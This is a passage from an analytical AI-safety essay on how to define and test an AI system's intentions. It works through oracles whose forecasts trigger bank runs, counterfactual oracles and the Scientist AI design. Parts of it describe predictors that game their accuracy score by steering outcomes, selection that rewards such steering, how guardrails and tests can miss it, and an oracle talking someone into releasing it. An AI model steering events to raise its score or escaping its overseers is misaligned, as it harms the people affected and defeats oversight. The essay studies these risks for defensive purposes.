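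The intentions we attribute to an agent also depend on which alternatives we compare its action with. Suppose a man can save George, save both Tom and Jim but lose his new shoes, or do nothing. He values each life at 10, his shoes at 10.5 and the trouble of a rescue at −1. Saving George is therefore worth 9 and saving the other two is worth 8.5, so he saves George. If we compare this only with doing nothing, he intends only to save George. If we also compare it with saving Tom and Jim, he intends to protect his shoes as well. An auditor who compares an AI system's answer only with giving no answer could similarly miss what the system was avoiding.

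An earlier definition, by Kleiman-Weiner and other colleagues in 2015, depends on what the agent would do if an effect could not happen. Ashton shows that it gives the same result for the plane example. The man would go shopping if the insurer were certain to refuse to pay, but he would still plant the bomb if the passengers were certain to survive.

The man is still to blame for the deaths. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness separately from intention, by how much more likely an action made the harm than an alternative would have. They reduce it if the alternative required special effort or sacrifice from the agent. The bomb raises the probability of the deaths from 0 to 1. If shopping takes no special effort or sacrifice, the man's degree of blameworthiness for the deaths is 1, the highest possible, although he doesn't intend them. This notion is broader than blame for the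 reasons someone acted on.

### Effects that are almost certain

Criminal courts often must find intent to convict someone of murder, and they don't want to acquit the plane bomber. In *R v Woollin*, the House of Lords approved a direction that a jury may find the necessary intention if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised it. Lawyers call this oblique intent, to distinguish it from direct intent towards an end or a means.

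Ashton adds oblique intent to the formal definitions. Suppose an agent intends a result *o* by doing *a*. It obliquely intends a separate effect *x* if either of these is true:

- P(*x*, given *a*) > *C*
- P(*x* and *o*, given *a*) ÷ P(*o*, given *a*) > *C*

Here *C* is a threshold between 0 and 1, which a court would presumably set close to 1. The side effect must then be almost certain to follow from the action, or almost certain to follow if the action achieves its purpose.

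The second condition covers unreliable bombs. If the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the probability of the deaths is only 0.015. But the man gets his money only if the plane explodes, and then the passengers die, so the second ratio is 0.015 ÷ 0.015 = 1 and he obliquely intends the deaths. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, also by Ashton, gives the same result if the police have sold him a fake bomb that could never explode, because the result depends on the chance he thought it had when he planted it.

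The formula does not refer to what the agent values, which should make it easier to apply to a machine. But it counts every nearly certain effect as obliquely intended. Ashton notes that, under the formula, the man obliquely intends not to go shopping. Anyone who uses the formula therefore needs a separate account of which effects matter.

The same paper offers a looser definition of direct intent, which lets us infer that an agent aimed at a foreseeable result if it had an alternative less likely to cause that result. Taken literally, this makes the deaths directly intended, because the alternative, shopping, would kill nobody. It would also make almost any avoidable side effect directly intended, so few effects would count as only obliquely intended.

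For an engineer, oblique intent measures how closely a harm accompanies an aim under present conditions. She can't use it to predict whether the system would restore the harm if achieving the aim no longer involved it. If the airline gave every passenger a parachute, the plane bomber would have no reason to sabotage the parachutes, although he had obliquely intended every death.

### Comparing policies

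Ward and colleagues adapt the approach to systems that follow a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. They also distinguish between settings, which are the different ways that chance factors could turn out, such as whether a bomb works. An agent following policy *π* intentionally causes the outcomes of *O* in a setting if there are a set of variables *Y* that includes *O*, a collection of settings *W* that includes this one for *O*, and another available policy *π̂* such that

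EU(*π*) ≤ EU(*π̂*; *Y* as under *π* in *W*),

and no smaller choice of *Y* or *W* would be enough. In words, we compare the agent's policy with another it could have followed. We suppose that the other policy would also have produced certain outcomes, but only in certain settings. If that makes it at least as good, those outcomes were the agent's reason for choosing as it did. The minimality condition then removes any outcome or setting that the reason doesn't need.

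With the unreliable bomb, planting is worth 0.015 × 90 = 1.35, which still beats 1 for shopping. Suppose the man goes shopping but still receives the payout in the settings where the bomb would have worked. Shopping is then worth 1 + 0.015 × 100 = 2.5, which is more than 1.35, so he intentionally causes the payout in those settings. If we instead guarantee the deaths in those settings, shopping is worth 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, which is less than 1.35, so the deaths are again unintended.

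Ward and colleagues introduced settings to fix a fault in the older definition, which required an intended result to be the best one. For example, an algorithm that recommends videos to maximise watching time does best when a user falls asleep with the app running. This sometimes happens, but the algorithm can't cause it. Under the older definition, the algorithm intends only this outcome, and not the watching that its recommendations actually cause. Ward and colleagues' definition excludes any outcome that would have been the same under every policy. So if a clerical error would have led the insurer to pay the bomber anyway, he did not intentionally cause that payment.

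We can also use the definition to detect concern about a harm. Suppose the man assigns the deaths a value of −200. Planting the bomb is now worth −100 to him, so he goes shopping instead. If we guarantee that the passengers will survive, planting it is worth 100 and he plants it. He was therefore going shopping so that they would live. A similar test could distinguish a system that gives weight to a harm from one that is indifferent to it, provided that the weight is large enough to affect its choice. At −10 the weight is too small, and the man plants the bomb whether or not the passengers will survive.

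### The problem of closeness

These definitions depend on having the right causal model, and small changes to a model can change what an agent intends. The problem of closeness, which led Quinn to widen the doctrine of double effect, is a version of the same difficulty. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that Terror Bomber only needs the civilians to appear dead until the enemy surrenders. His plan would still work if they hid in deep shelters and came out afterwards. Very few plans require anyone to actually be dead, so almost any killer can claim to have intended something just short of killing. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* warns that the doctrine would then condemn very few acts for using harm as a means.

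One answer is that the bomber's chosen way of making people seem dead is to make them dead, so he does intend their deaths. Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, gives this answer but thinks it fails in harder cases. In one, a truthful magnate promises to save a million lives if you go into his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see. The first mammal you see is the zookeeper, and you kill him. You say that you intended to kill a mammal and didn't care whether it was human. Nobody would accept the excuse, but it may be an accurate account of your reasons.

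Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss this problem using the Loop case, where a bystander turns the trolley so that one man's body will stop it. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, and the impact is what stops the trolley, she intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has only a variable for his death, and his death stops the trolley, she intends to kill him. They suggest the second model for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. That rule is sensible, but anyone defending the bystander would always have a reason to argue for the first model.

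Quinn's wider version of the principle covers any case in which an agent deliberately involves people in his plans in a way that harms them. Terror Bomber means his bombs to hit the civilians, so the principle covers his raid even if he doesn't strictly need anyone dead. It still doesn't cover the harm to the plane passengers, because the man has no use for them.

McMahan objects to Quinn's principle with an example. You ask your rich uncle to run out in the rain and close your car windows, and lightning kills him, a one-in-a-million accident. You involved him in your plans and it harmed him, so the principle seems to treat this as harmful use, which is absurd. Quinn avoids this result by applying the principle only where the act would violate somebody's rights even without the intention. But suppose you send your uncle out hoping that lightning will strike him, so that you inherit his money.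 The principle ought to condemn this, but Quinn's restriction excludes it, because asking a man to close some windows doesn't violate his rights.

Pruss would look instead at what a plan accomplishes. The mammal the killer set out to kill was the zookeeper, so he accomplished the zookeeper's death, whatever description he had in mind. Similarly, a chief executive who orders a subordinate to win a contract by any means accomplishes a bombing if that is how the subordinate wins it. This view is attractive when someone sets a goal and leaves the means open. It still doesn't cover the deaths of the plane passengers, which are a further effect of the explosion and not part of the plan. On Pruss's view, we would have to condemn the plane bombing because killing the passengers is grossly disproportionate to the insurance money gained.

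### Whether closeness matters for safety

A defender of double effect has to decide whether intending to make people seem dead is close enough to intending to kill them. Someone who only wants to predict the harm can ask what the agent would do if only one of the two happened. Terror Bomber would go home if the civilians were safe in shelters and the enemy believed them dead, but he would bomb again if they died and the enemy didn't hear about it, so he is pursuing the appearance of death. The man in the zoo would have shot a fox just as readily, so the danger he poses to people depends on how often the first mammal he meets is a person. In both cases, as with the attackers outside the fortress, we can predict the harm without deciding whether the agent "really" intended it.

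In the two versions of the uncle case, you will also act differently when the next storm comes. If you only wanted the windows closed, you will leave your uncle indoors once the car is in the garage, but if you wanted his money, you will think of another errand to send him outside.

A narrow description of the aim can be useful because it shows what else would satisfy the agent. A convincing hoax would protect the civilians from Terror Bomber, and an early cheque would protect the passengers. If an engineer can find a harmless way to achieve a system's aim, they may not need to stop the system from pursuing it.

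A harm can be so closely tied to another effect that a tester can't create a situation in which one occurs without the other. She then can't tell which of the two the system is pursuing, and her forecasts will be the same whichever she assumes until such a situation arises.

### Tests on trained systems

To avoid having to know a system's beliefs and values, Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural definition. Let *Γ*(*M*) be the policy a system adopts in an environment *M*. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if

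*Γ*(*M*) ≠ *Γ*(*M* with *Y* as under *π* in *W*),

where *Y* includes the outcome and, as before, no smaller choice of *Y* or *W* would be enough. In words, the system changes its policy once those outcomes are guaranteed. Ward and colleagues prove that this agrees with their other definition if the system always finds the best policy, however the environment changes, and chooses its original policy over an alternative only for a strict gain. Without those assumptions the definition is very liberal. A thermostat that turns off the heating when the room is already warm seems to meet it. That would be an odd basis for blame, but it's a fair prediction of what the thermostat will do.

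Ward and colleagues first apply the definition to other researchers' results in CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still went to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin didn't change the agent's policy, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent had trained with the coin in many places. When the coin was right in front of it, this agent no longer headed for the end of the level, so it had intended to get the coin.

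They then tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, by adding a sentence to a prompt and comparing the replies. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended a 325-milligram tablet, unless he was allergic. This suggests the first reply was meant to get him to seek help.

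In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana" once. It hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but kept hinting if he mentioned an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered him towards "monkey" first and, once he had said it, towards "banana". It treated the first word as a means to the second.

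These are single example exchanges, so they illustrate the method but don't show how reliable it is. GPT-4 is also far behind current models. The banana test is the most convincing because the comparison with an apple shows that GPT-4 was not simply reacting to any mention of fruit.

Ward and colleagues guarantee an outcome and see whether the system stops working for it. In 2026, Gervais and Nay instead sabotaged an agent that was building a web server, blocking its route to the outcome to see whether it would look for another. This is a variation test, which changes the circumstances to see whether a system adjusts its conduct to preserve an effect. It bears more directly on robust pursuit, but Gervais and Nay applied it only to a task they had assigned. To learn about a suspected harm, an engineer would want to guarantee the harm in some trials and block it in others.

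### What behaviour leaves open

One of Ward and colleagues' own examples shows how the method can mislead. A user gave GPT-4 French instructions for making the explosive C-4 and asked for an English translation, which it supplied. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. The behavioural definition therefore implies that GPT-4 had intended him to learn this, because it stopped helping when he said he already knew.

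Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it did not intend to teach him about C-4. Or it may have understood the connection from the start, and the mention of C-4 changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named an explosive. A control prompt in which the user named C-4 without claiming to know about it would help separate these effects, though it wouldn't show which of the two readings is right.

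Testers of language models usually can't guarantee an outcome and can only state in the prompt that it has happened. If a model doubts a claim that an ambulance is coming, or recognises the prompt as a test, its reply is evidence about how it treats such claims and may reveal little about its aims.

A system that fails to adapt is also hard to interpret. The first CoinRun agent may have been indifferent to the coin, or it may have been unable to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. Its skill at reaching the end of the level rules out general incompetence, but it could still have failed to recognise the coin. Ward and colleagues' proof avoids this problem by assuming a system that always finds the best policy, and they say it is unclear how far language models do this.

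The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of outcomes. The man with two insurance policies shows that guaranteeing one outcome at a time can miss an intention, so the tester has to try combinations too. Ten outcomes have 1,023 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect that only a few outcomes will matter in practice, which would keep the calculation manageable. That is plausible when the tester already knows roughly what the system values, but less reassuring when she is looking for an aim that nobody gave it.

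## Whether an oracle trained for accuracy aims at the effects of its answers

An oracle trained only to forecast accurately may still learn to aim at the effects of its answers. Its forecast of a bank run can be accurate because it anticipated the run or because the forecast caused it, and a training method that scores only accuracy may reward both. Whether the oracle learns to cause runs in order to make its forecasts accurate depends on the details of the method.

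### The bank story in numbers

Suppose the oracle gives a probability that the bank will fail, and the editor prints it. If the printed probability is below 0.5, savers stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.3. If it is 0.5 or more, savers rush to withdraw and the bank fails with probability 0.98. These figures are illustrative.

Two forecasts are consistent with their own effects. A forecast of 0.3 keeps savers calm, so 0.3 is correct, and a forecast of 0.98 starts a run, so 0.98 is also correct. A forecast of 0.6 would be wrong because it would start a run and raise the probability to 0.98.

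The oracle's trainers score it by squared error, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the bank fails, 0 if it survives). A forecast of 0.3 has an error of 0.49 if the bank fails and 0.09 if it survives, so its expected error is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. The same calculation for 0.98 gives 0.0196. An oracle that picks the answer with the lowest expected error therefore publishes 0.98 and causes the run.

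If the oracle could only say "fail" or "survive" and either would come true, accuracy would give it no way to choose. Probabilities do give it a way. If the forecast is *p* and the bank then fails with probability *q*, the expected error is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term measures how unpredictable the event is. The second is the forecaster's own mistake, which is zero for every consistent answer. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster that can't influence the event does best by reporting what it believes, and it can reduce only the second term. An oracle whose forecasts change *q* can also reduce the first term by making the event easier to predict.

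Such an oracle would cause some very healthy banks to fail. If a bank had only a 0.05 probability of failing when savers stayed calm, the calm answer would have an expected error of 0.0475, which is still worse than 0.0196. The oracle would give the calm answer only if that probability were below 0.02.

Another oracle might revise a first guess until it is consistent. It calculates how probable the event would be if the editor printed the guess, takes that probability as its new guess, and repeats this until the number stops changing. Starting from 0.6, it settles on 0.98, though it would have settled on 0.3 if it had started from 0.4. It never compares the errors of the two consistent answers, so it reaches 0.98 only because its first guess happened to be above 0.5.

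### Changing the outcome that did not happen

Both oracles publish 0.98, and the bank will almost certainly fail either way. We can tell them apart with a variation test. Suppose a regulator arranges a loan that lowers the bank's probability of failure to 0.01 if savers stay calm. A run would still be as likely to make the bank fail as before.

The calm answer now has an expected error of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, which is lower than 0.0196. The score-maximising oracle switches to 0.01 and the bank probably survives. The revising oracle, starting again from 0.6, still publishes 0.98. So the run was an intended effect for the score-maximising oracle, which was using it as a means to accuracy. The revising oracle predicted the run but did not choose its answer to cause one, so for that oracle the run was a foreseen side effect.

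A more obvious test, asking whether the oracle would change its answer if the bank could not fail, would not show what the oracle is aiming at. Both oracles would then publish 0, but so would any accurate forecaster, and if the bank were certain to fail, every accurate forecaster would publish 1. A forecaster's answer should change with the outcome whatever the forecaster is aiming at. Guaranteeing an outcome was informative when GPT-4 was trying to get someone to say "banana" because GPT-4's job was not to predict whether he would.

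The regulator's loan is more revealing because it changes only what would have happened if the oracle had given the other answer. A forecaster that reports what will happen after it publishes 0.98 has no reason to respond to that change.

An oracle that wanted the bank to fail would also stay at 0.98, so a tester who sees no change can't conclude that the run was an accident. To tell the two apart, she can also change the first guess. From 0.4 the revising oracle goes to 0.3, while an oracle that wants the bank to fail publishes 0.98 wherever it starts. News of the loan might also lower the revising oracle's first guess and make it switch for an innocent reason. The tester therefore has to hold the first guess fixed, which is easy in this example. In a large neural network, the equivalent of a first guess depends on the random starting weights and the training data, so she may need to compare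 many training runs.

### Which training methods reward the run

The two oracles correspond to a distinction in machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected error once we count its effects on the world. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the outcomes it brings about. In the original bank example, 0.98 is both optimal and stable, while 0.3 is stable but not optimal.

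Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose that it lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5). The only stable forecast, meaning one that equals the probability it produces, is 0.75. But the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is about 0.83, although the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. This forecast overstates the chance of heads, but it also pushes the coin towards heads and makes it easier to predict, so the expected error falls from 0.1875 to about 0.1833.

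Companies often retrain a model on new data when its predictions drift. Someone who starts by forecasting a 0.5 chance of heads for the coin would see heads 70% of the time and change the forecast to 0.7, then to 0.74 and 0.748, approaching the stable answer of 0.75. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this if the loss function is well behaved and outcomes don't change too much in response to the model. Otherwise it can fail to settle. If a regulator rescued the bank only when the forecast was 0.5 or more, retraining could swing between high and low forecasts forever.

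*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to a broad class of algorithms that learn as they go, and argues that ordinary supervised learning tends towards stability. This is reassuring about what an oracle aims at, because retraining fits the model to outcomes that have already happened and doesn't reward it for having caused them. The effects can still be harmful, since the bank run is also a stable outcome. A good track record doesn't show that an oracle leaves outcomes alone. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that actively shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

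Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether trainers could avoid the problem by choosing a better scoring rule. In their bank example, the probability of a run rises smoothly with the forecast, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all consistent. Under squared error, 0.1 and 0.9 tie for the best consistent forecast, with an expected error of 0.09. A forecast of 1 has a lower expected error, 0.054, even though the probability of a run is then 0.946. An oracle that maximised its score would make a run likely and also overstate its probability.

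They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring answer is almost never consistent. For yes-or-no questions, trainers can choose a scoring rule that makes the inaccuracy as small as they like if they know a limit on how strongly the world reacts to forecasts. But the rule must then reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, and it still favours either the highest or the lowest consistent answer. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the inaccuracy arbitrarily small.

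A more promising approach is to hold the outcome fixed while improving the forecast, as retraining does. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that which consistent answer the model gives then depends on accidents such as the starting point. They suggest this could be safer, because the model isn't choosing among those answers to serve any goal. By contrast, reinforcement learning that rewarded the oracle for each published forecast could teach it to cause runs, because after trying both answers on many similar banks, it would get more reward for 0.98.

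### Selection can bring the incentive back

Even if retraining gives an individual oracle no reason to cause a run, a company might keep whichever oracles have the best records. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study how selection like this can alter what a system learns. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there.

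In one of their tests, a system predicts two random numbers that average zero. The best immediate prediction for both is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable on the next round, which lowers future errors. A system that makes the high prediction accepts a worse score now to make the world more predictable later.

Ordinary gradient-based training passed this test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This produced high levels of failure, although the measure of performance was the same. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training also produced earlier, faster and larger shifts in users' interests.

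For example, suppose 100 revising oracles each serve a separate town with a bank like the one in the original example. Their first guesses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half the oracles settle on 0.3 and half on 0.98. Those at 0.98 have far lower errors, so if the company replaces the 20 worst oracles with copies of the 20 best after each round, none of the oracles at 0.3 are left after three rounds. This assumes each round is long enough to average out luck.

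None of the surviving oracles compares a calm town with a panicked one. If the regulator arranges the loan, each still answers 0.98, so a tester who looks at one oracle will think the run is an accident. But if the company repeats the training and selection with the loan in place, it will keep the oracles that answer 0.01 and discard those in the panicked towns. The process selects for predictable towns even though no individual oracle aims at one. A tester therefore has to vary the conditions under which the company trains and selects its oracles, as well as those under which it uses them.

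Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner would not benefit from changes it had made. This worked in their simple tests but not in the recommender. They also stress that a behaviour may still occur incidentally after the incentive for it is removed. Their experiments are small, but that point holds for oracles of any size.

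The AI safety researcher Abram Demski wrote a short story about these problems, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). In it, a start-up is building a machine to predict everything. An intern objects that the machine will often have to choose between several valid predictions, each leading to a different future. The head of the company replies that it could stay objective by choosing at random. The intern thinks the choice matters far too much to leave to chance, so the machine should learn human values and pick the prediction that leads to the best future.

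Both suggestions have drawbacks. Choosing at random leaves the oracle without an aim but will sometimes ruin the bank, and picking the best future gives it a very large aim. Demski's story also points to the danger that people rewarded for accurate forecasts will act to make their forecasts come true. This has happened on a small scale. FiveThirtyEight reported that traders on PredictIt, a political betting site, created fake polls to fool other traders and the media.

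### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke remove the oracle's incentive to influence events by scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads. In their counterfactual oracle, a random device occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automated system later scores the hidden answer against what happened. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no score and shuts down before people read its answer.

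The reward is *I* × *S*, where *S* is a proper score for the forecast and *I* is 1 if the device hides the answer and 0 otherwise. An answer that people read always earns 0, so the oracle has no incentive to influence them. It does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody saw its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this as two linked worlds, the actual one and one in which the answer goes unread, and the score depends only on the second.

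If savers who see no forecast stay calm, the counterfactual oracle publishes 0.3 in the original example and 0.01 after the regulator's loan. It would publish the same numbers even if savers were twice as nervous about forecasts of failure, because their reactions don't affect its score. So it passes a variation test that the score-maximising oracle fails.

The counterfactual oracle can still start a run. Suppose a weaker bank would fail with probability 0.6 if nobody published anything. The oracle answers 0.6, the editor prints it, and the bank fails with probability 0.98. The oracle did not aim at the run and may not have represented it, but the savers have still lost their money. Anyone who reads 0.6 as the bank's actual chance of failure will also be wrong.

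This kind of error can be useful in warnings. Suppose a bridge will collapse with probability 0.9 unless the city repairs it, and any forecast of 0.5 or more leads to repairs that reduce the probability to 0.02. No forecast can match the probability that results from it, because a forecast high enough to prompt repairs is then too high, and any lower forecast leaves the probability at 0.9. The counterfactual oracle gives 0.9, the risk without repairs, which is what the city needs to know.

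The design also demands a lot from its users. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that a question must be specific enough for an automated system to score the answer. If the editor asks whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to carry out the trial even when the device hides the oracle's answer. The oracle also learns only from hidden answers, so if the device hides one in a hundred, 10,000 questions provide about 100 training examples. And if the editor responds to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, the first will forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer, so an oracle may still influence the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids some of these difficulties with a variant that hides answers only in the model the oracle uses for planning.

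Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the system to a short list of safe answers. This makes it much harder for an oracle to talk someone into releasing it, but does little to protect the bank from a run. An oracle that may say only "fail" or "survive" will be right 98% of the time if it says "fail" and 70% if it says "survive". The answer "fail" is enough to start the run, and training for accuracy still favors it.

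*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead proposes scoring several predictors against each other, so that one predictor's gain is another's loss. If there are two predictors and a bank run makes both more accurate by the same amount, neither gains from it, which removes a reason to cause the run. The proposal concerns forecasts of what would happen under different decisions, so the editor would ask both predictors what to expect if he printed the story and if he didn't, and then decide for himself.

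### Scientist AI

The counterfactual oracle still maximises a reward, although its designers have arranged the reward so that the oracle gains nothing by influencing events. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators want to build a predictor that is unlikely to develop any preferences about the world. Their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, which would generate theories to explain its data and use them to estimate probabilities. They hope it could speed up research and check the actions of less trustworthy AI agents.

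The proposal in *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a system can predict what agents will do without being an agent itself. The paper compares such a system to the laws of physics, which predict where a falling apple will land regardless of who is sleeping under the tree. The hard part is training a capable predictor without giving it aims, and the proposal tries to remove two sources of them.

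One source of goals in a predictor is human writing. People write to persuade, sell and deceive, and a model trained to continue their text may learn to pursue goals as they do. Scientist AI's training data would therefore record who said what. If a columnist wrote that a bank was unsound, the predictor would learn that the columnist said so on that date, and would treat the bank's soundness as an unknown to estimate. It could then learn how columnists manipulate readers without learning to do so itself.

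The other source is feedback about effects. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, argues that training assistants to please people teaches them to care about the consequences of their outputs. Scientist AI's training would be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the predictor would learn from a fixed set of data and nothing that resulted from publishing its answers could affect that round of training. Developers would also have to choose between versions without comparing their records after release, which rules out the selection that ruined the towns.

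Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this into a mathematical argument. To cause a large and difficult harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few of the predictors that training could produce would do this by chance, and training has no signal that would seek them out. They prove, given their assumptions, that

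probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio makes the same point in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, saying that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

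The strongest case for the proposal is that, if it works, a more capable system is also safer, because more computing power brings the predictor closer to a single honest answer. In systems that pursue goals, by contrast, greater capability tends to mean more ways to reach those goals.

### How Scientist AI would answer the bank question

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested that the system could make forecasts for an imagined world in which it did not exist or had no influence. This proposal resembles the counterfactual oracle and has the same problem in the case of the weaker bank. In the 2026 papers, the predictor instead models its influence openly.

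Fornasiere and colleagues write that a predictor that ignores its own influence will make systematic errors, while one that takes it into account may have an incentive to use it. Their solution is to ask only conditional questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the system published 0.6. The predictor would answer 0.3 if the published number were below 0.5, and 0.98 otherwise. It doesn't decide which number to publish, so it can't choose one for its effect. The researchers say that getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

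The system then needs another way to choose between 0.3 and 0.98. Fornasiere and colleagues mention that it could choose without regard to consequences, for instance by picking the answer that commits least about the future. In the original example that is 0.3, the less certain of the two, and the bank has a fair chance of surviving. But after the regulator's loan the consistent answers are 0.01 and 0.98, and 0.98 is now the less certain. Picking it would destroy a bank that would have been 99% safe under the other answer. In both cases the rule picks the opposite answer to the score-maximising oracle, and the second case shows that it can cause terrible harm even though it doesn't select answers for their effects.

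In the later paper, Bengio and colleagues give a better answer. They leave the choice to ordinary software around the predictor, and that software follows explicit criteria, including safety, that people can audit. A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm would be if the system published an answer and if it withheld it. If publishing raises the odds by too much, the system withholds the answer. In the original example, withholding leaves the odds of failure at 3 to 7, assuming that silence doesn't alarm savers. Publishing 0.98 raises them to 49 to 1, about 114 times higher. A guardrail that limited the increase to tenfold would block 0.98 and allow 0.3.

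The guardrail can stop the run only because the predictor models the savers and reports what they would do. A counterfactual oracle does not need to learn how the savers would act. Because the predictor in the 2026 design has this information, the design relies on training to stop the predictor from exploiting it.

### Objections to Scientist AI

The theorem would not protect the bank. Bengio and colleagues limit it to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, because those harms require coordination, but one forecast is enough to start a bank run. The guardrail has to prevent harms of this kind, and it can do so only if people have counted bank failures as a harm and the predictor forecasts them well.

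Consequence-invariance also doesn't rule out all steering. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast sets the probability that it moves up, anywhere between ¼ and ¾. Every forecast in that range comes true, so a predictor could steer the number while remaining perfectly accurate. A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat mirror-image futures alike. It can't steer towards 5 from every starting point, because if it pushes the number up at 3, it must push it down at −3, which is away from 5. But it can still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. A bank's failure and its survival are not mirror images, so the requirement doesn't obviously settle which forecast the bank should get.

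A more familiar worry is that a capable predictor might develop a hidden aim, perhaps because some part of the network had developed its own goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a part would either show up in the explanations the system has to give or make a coordinated pattern of errors, which their argument treats as rare. They admit that the system might hold beliefs it can't express in words. How reassuring their reply is depends on *C*, which nobody has measured for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* should be small because training doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors, though they allow that accidental correlations could still favour them.

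There is also no finished system to test. The 2026 paper sets out what the step that labels the training data must achieve but doesn't supply a complete method, and it says that consequence-invariance is hard to verify from behaviour. It excludes deliberate misuse and the safety of agents that other people build around the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as complementary to assurance of the whole system. In its example, an agent proposes installing a software patch, the predictor forecasts the patch's effects, and a separate layer compares the forecast with safety limits before allowing the installation.

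### What each design removes

The designs give different answers to the two versions of the bank question. In both versions, a forecast of 0.5 or more leads to failure with probability 0.98, and savers who see no forecast stay calm.

| Design | Answer if a calm bank fails with probability 0.3 | Answer if a calm bank fails with probability 0.01 | What the design removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the lowest expected error | 0.98 | 0.01 | Neither the aim nor the effect |
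| Revise a first guess of 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.98 | The aim |
| Score only unread answers | 0.3 | 0.01 | The aim, but not the effect on weaker banks |
| Scientist AI, choosing the answer that commits least | 0.3 | 0.98 | The aim, if training works as planned |
| Scientist AI with a guardrail against bank failures | 0.3 | 0.01 | The aim, if training works as planned, and the effects that the guardrail catches |

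Only the last design checks what publication would do to the bank, which gives it an advantage. But it measures the harm against what would happen if the system gave no forecast, and withholding a forecast can also have effects. Suppose the newspaper prints a forecast for every bank in the country each Monday, and readers learn that the guardrail withholds only the forecasts that might start a run. A blank space next to a bank's name would then be as alarming as a forecast of 0.98. The editor could deal with this by withholding some forecasts at random, or by never printing forecasts about individual banks.

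## Whether the users of an oracle supply the intent it lacks

Even if one of these designs produced an oracle with no aims, the people who question it would still have their own. An investor who has bet against a bank wants the bank to fail, and he can ask the oracle how that might happen. The oracle's lack of aims may then protect the bank much less than the oracle's builders hoped.

### The operator's loop

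Suppose the investor asks what would be most likely to make the bank fail. The oracle answers that a rise in interest rates would. This is accurate, but he can't use it because he doesn't set interest rates. He then asks what one person with a modest budget could do. The oracle answers that a gloomy forecast in the newspaper would start a run, so he sends the editor a gloomy analysis, and savers begin to withdraw their money.

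The government then guarantees deposits and the run stops. An oracle without aims does nothing in response. But the investor comes back, describes the guarantee and asks what could still make the bank fail. The oracle names the bank's largest borrower, and the investor starts spreading doubts about the borrower's finances.

An oracle that aimed at the failure could have made the same move from the savers to the borrower. This one only answered each question honestly. The investor provided the persistence by rejecting answers he couldn't use, acting on the ones he could, and reporting the obstacle when he met it. A tester who applied the variation test to the investor and the oracle together would find that they tried to restore the harm, though she would find no such attempt if she tested the oracle alone.

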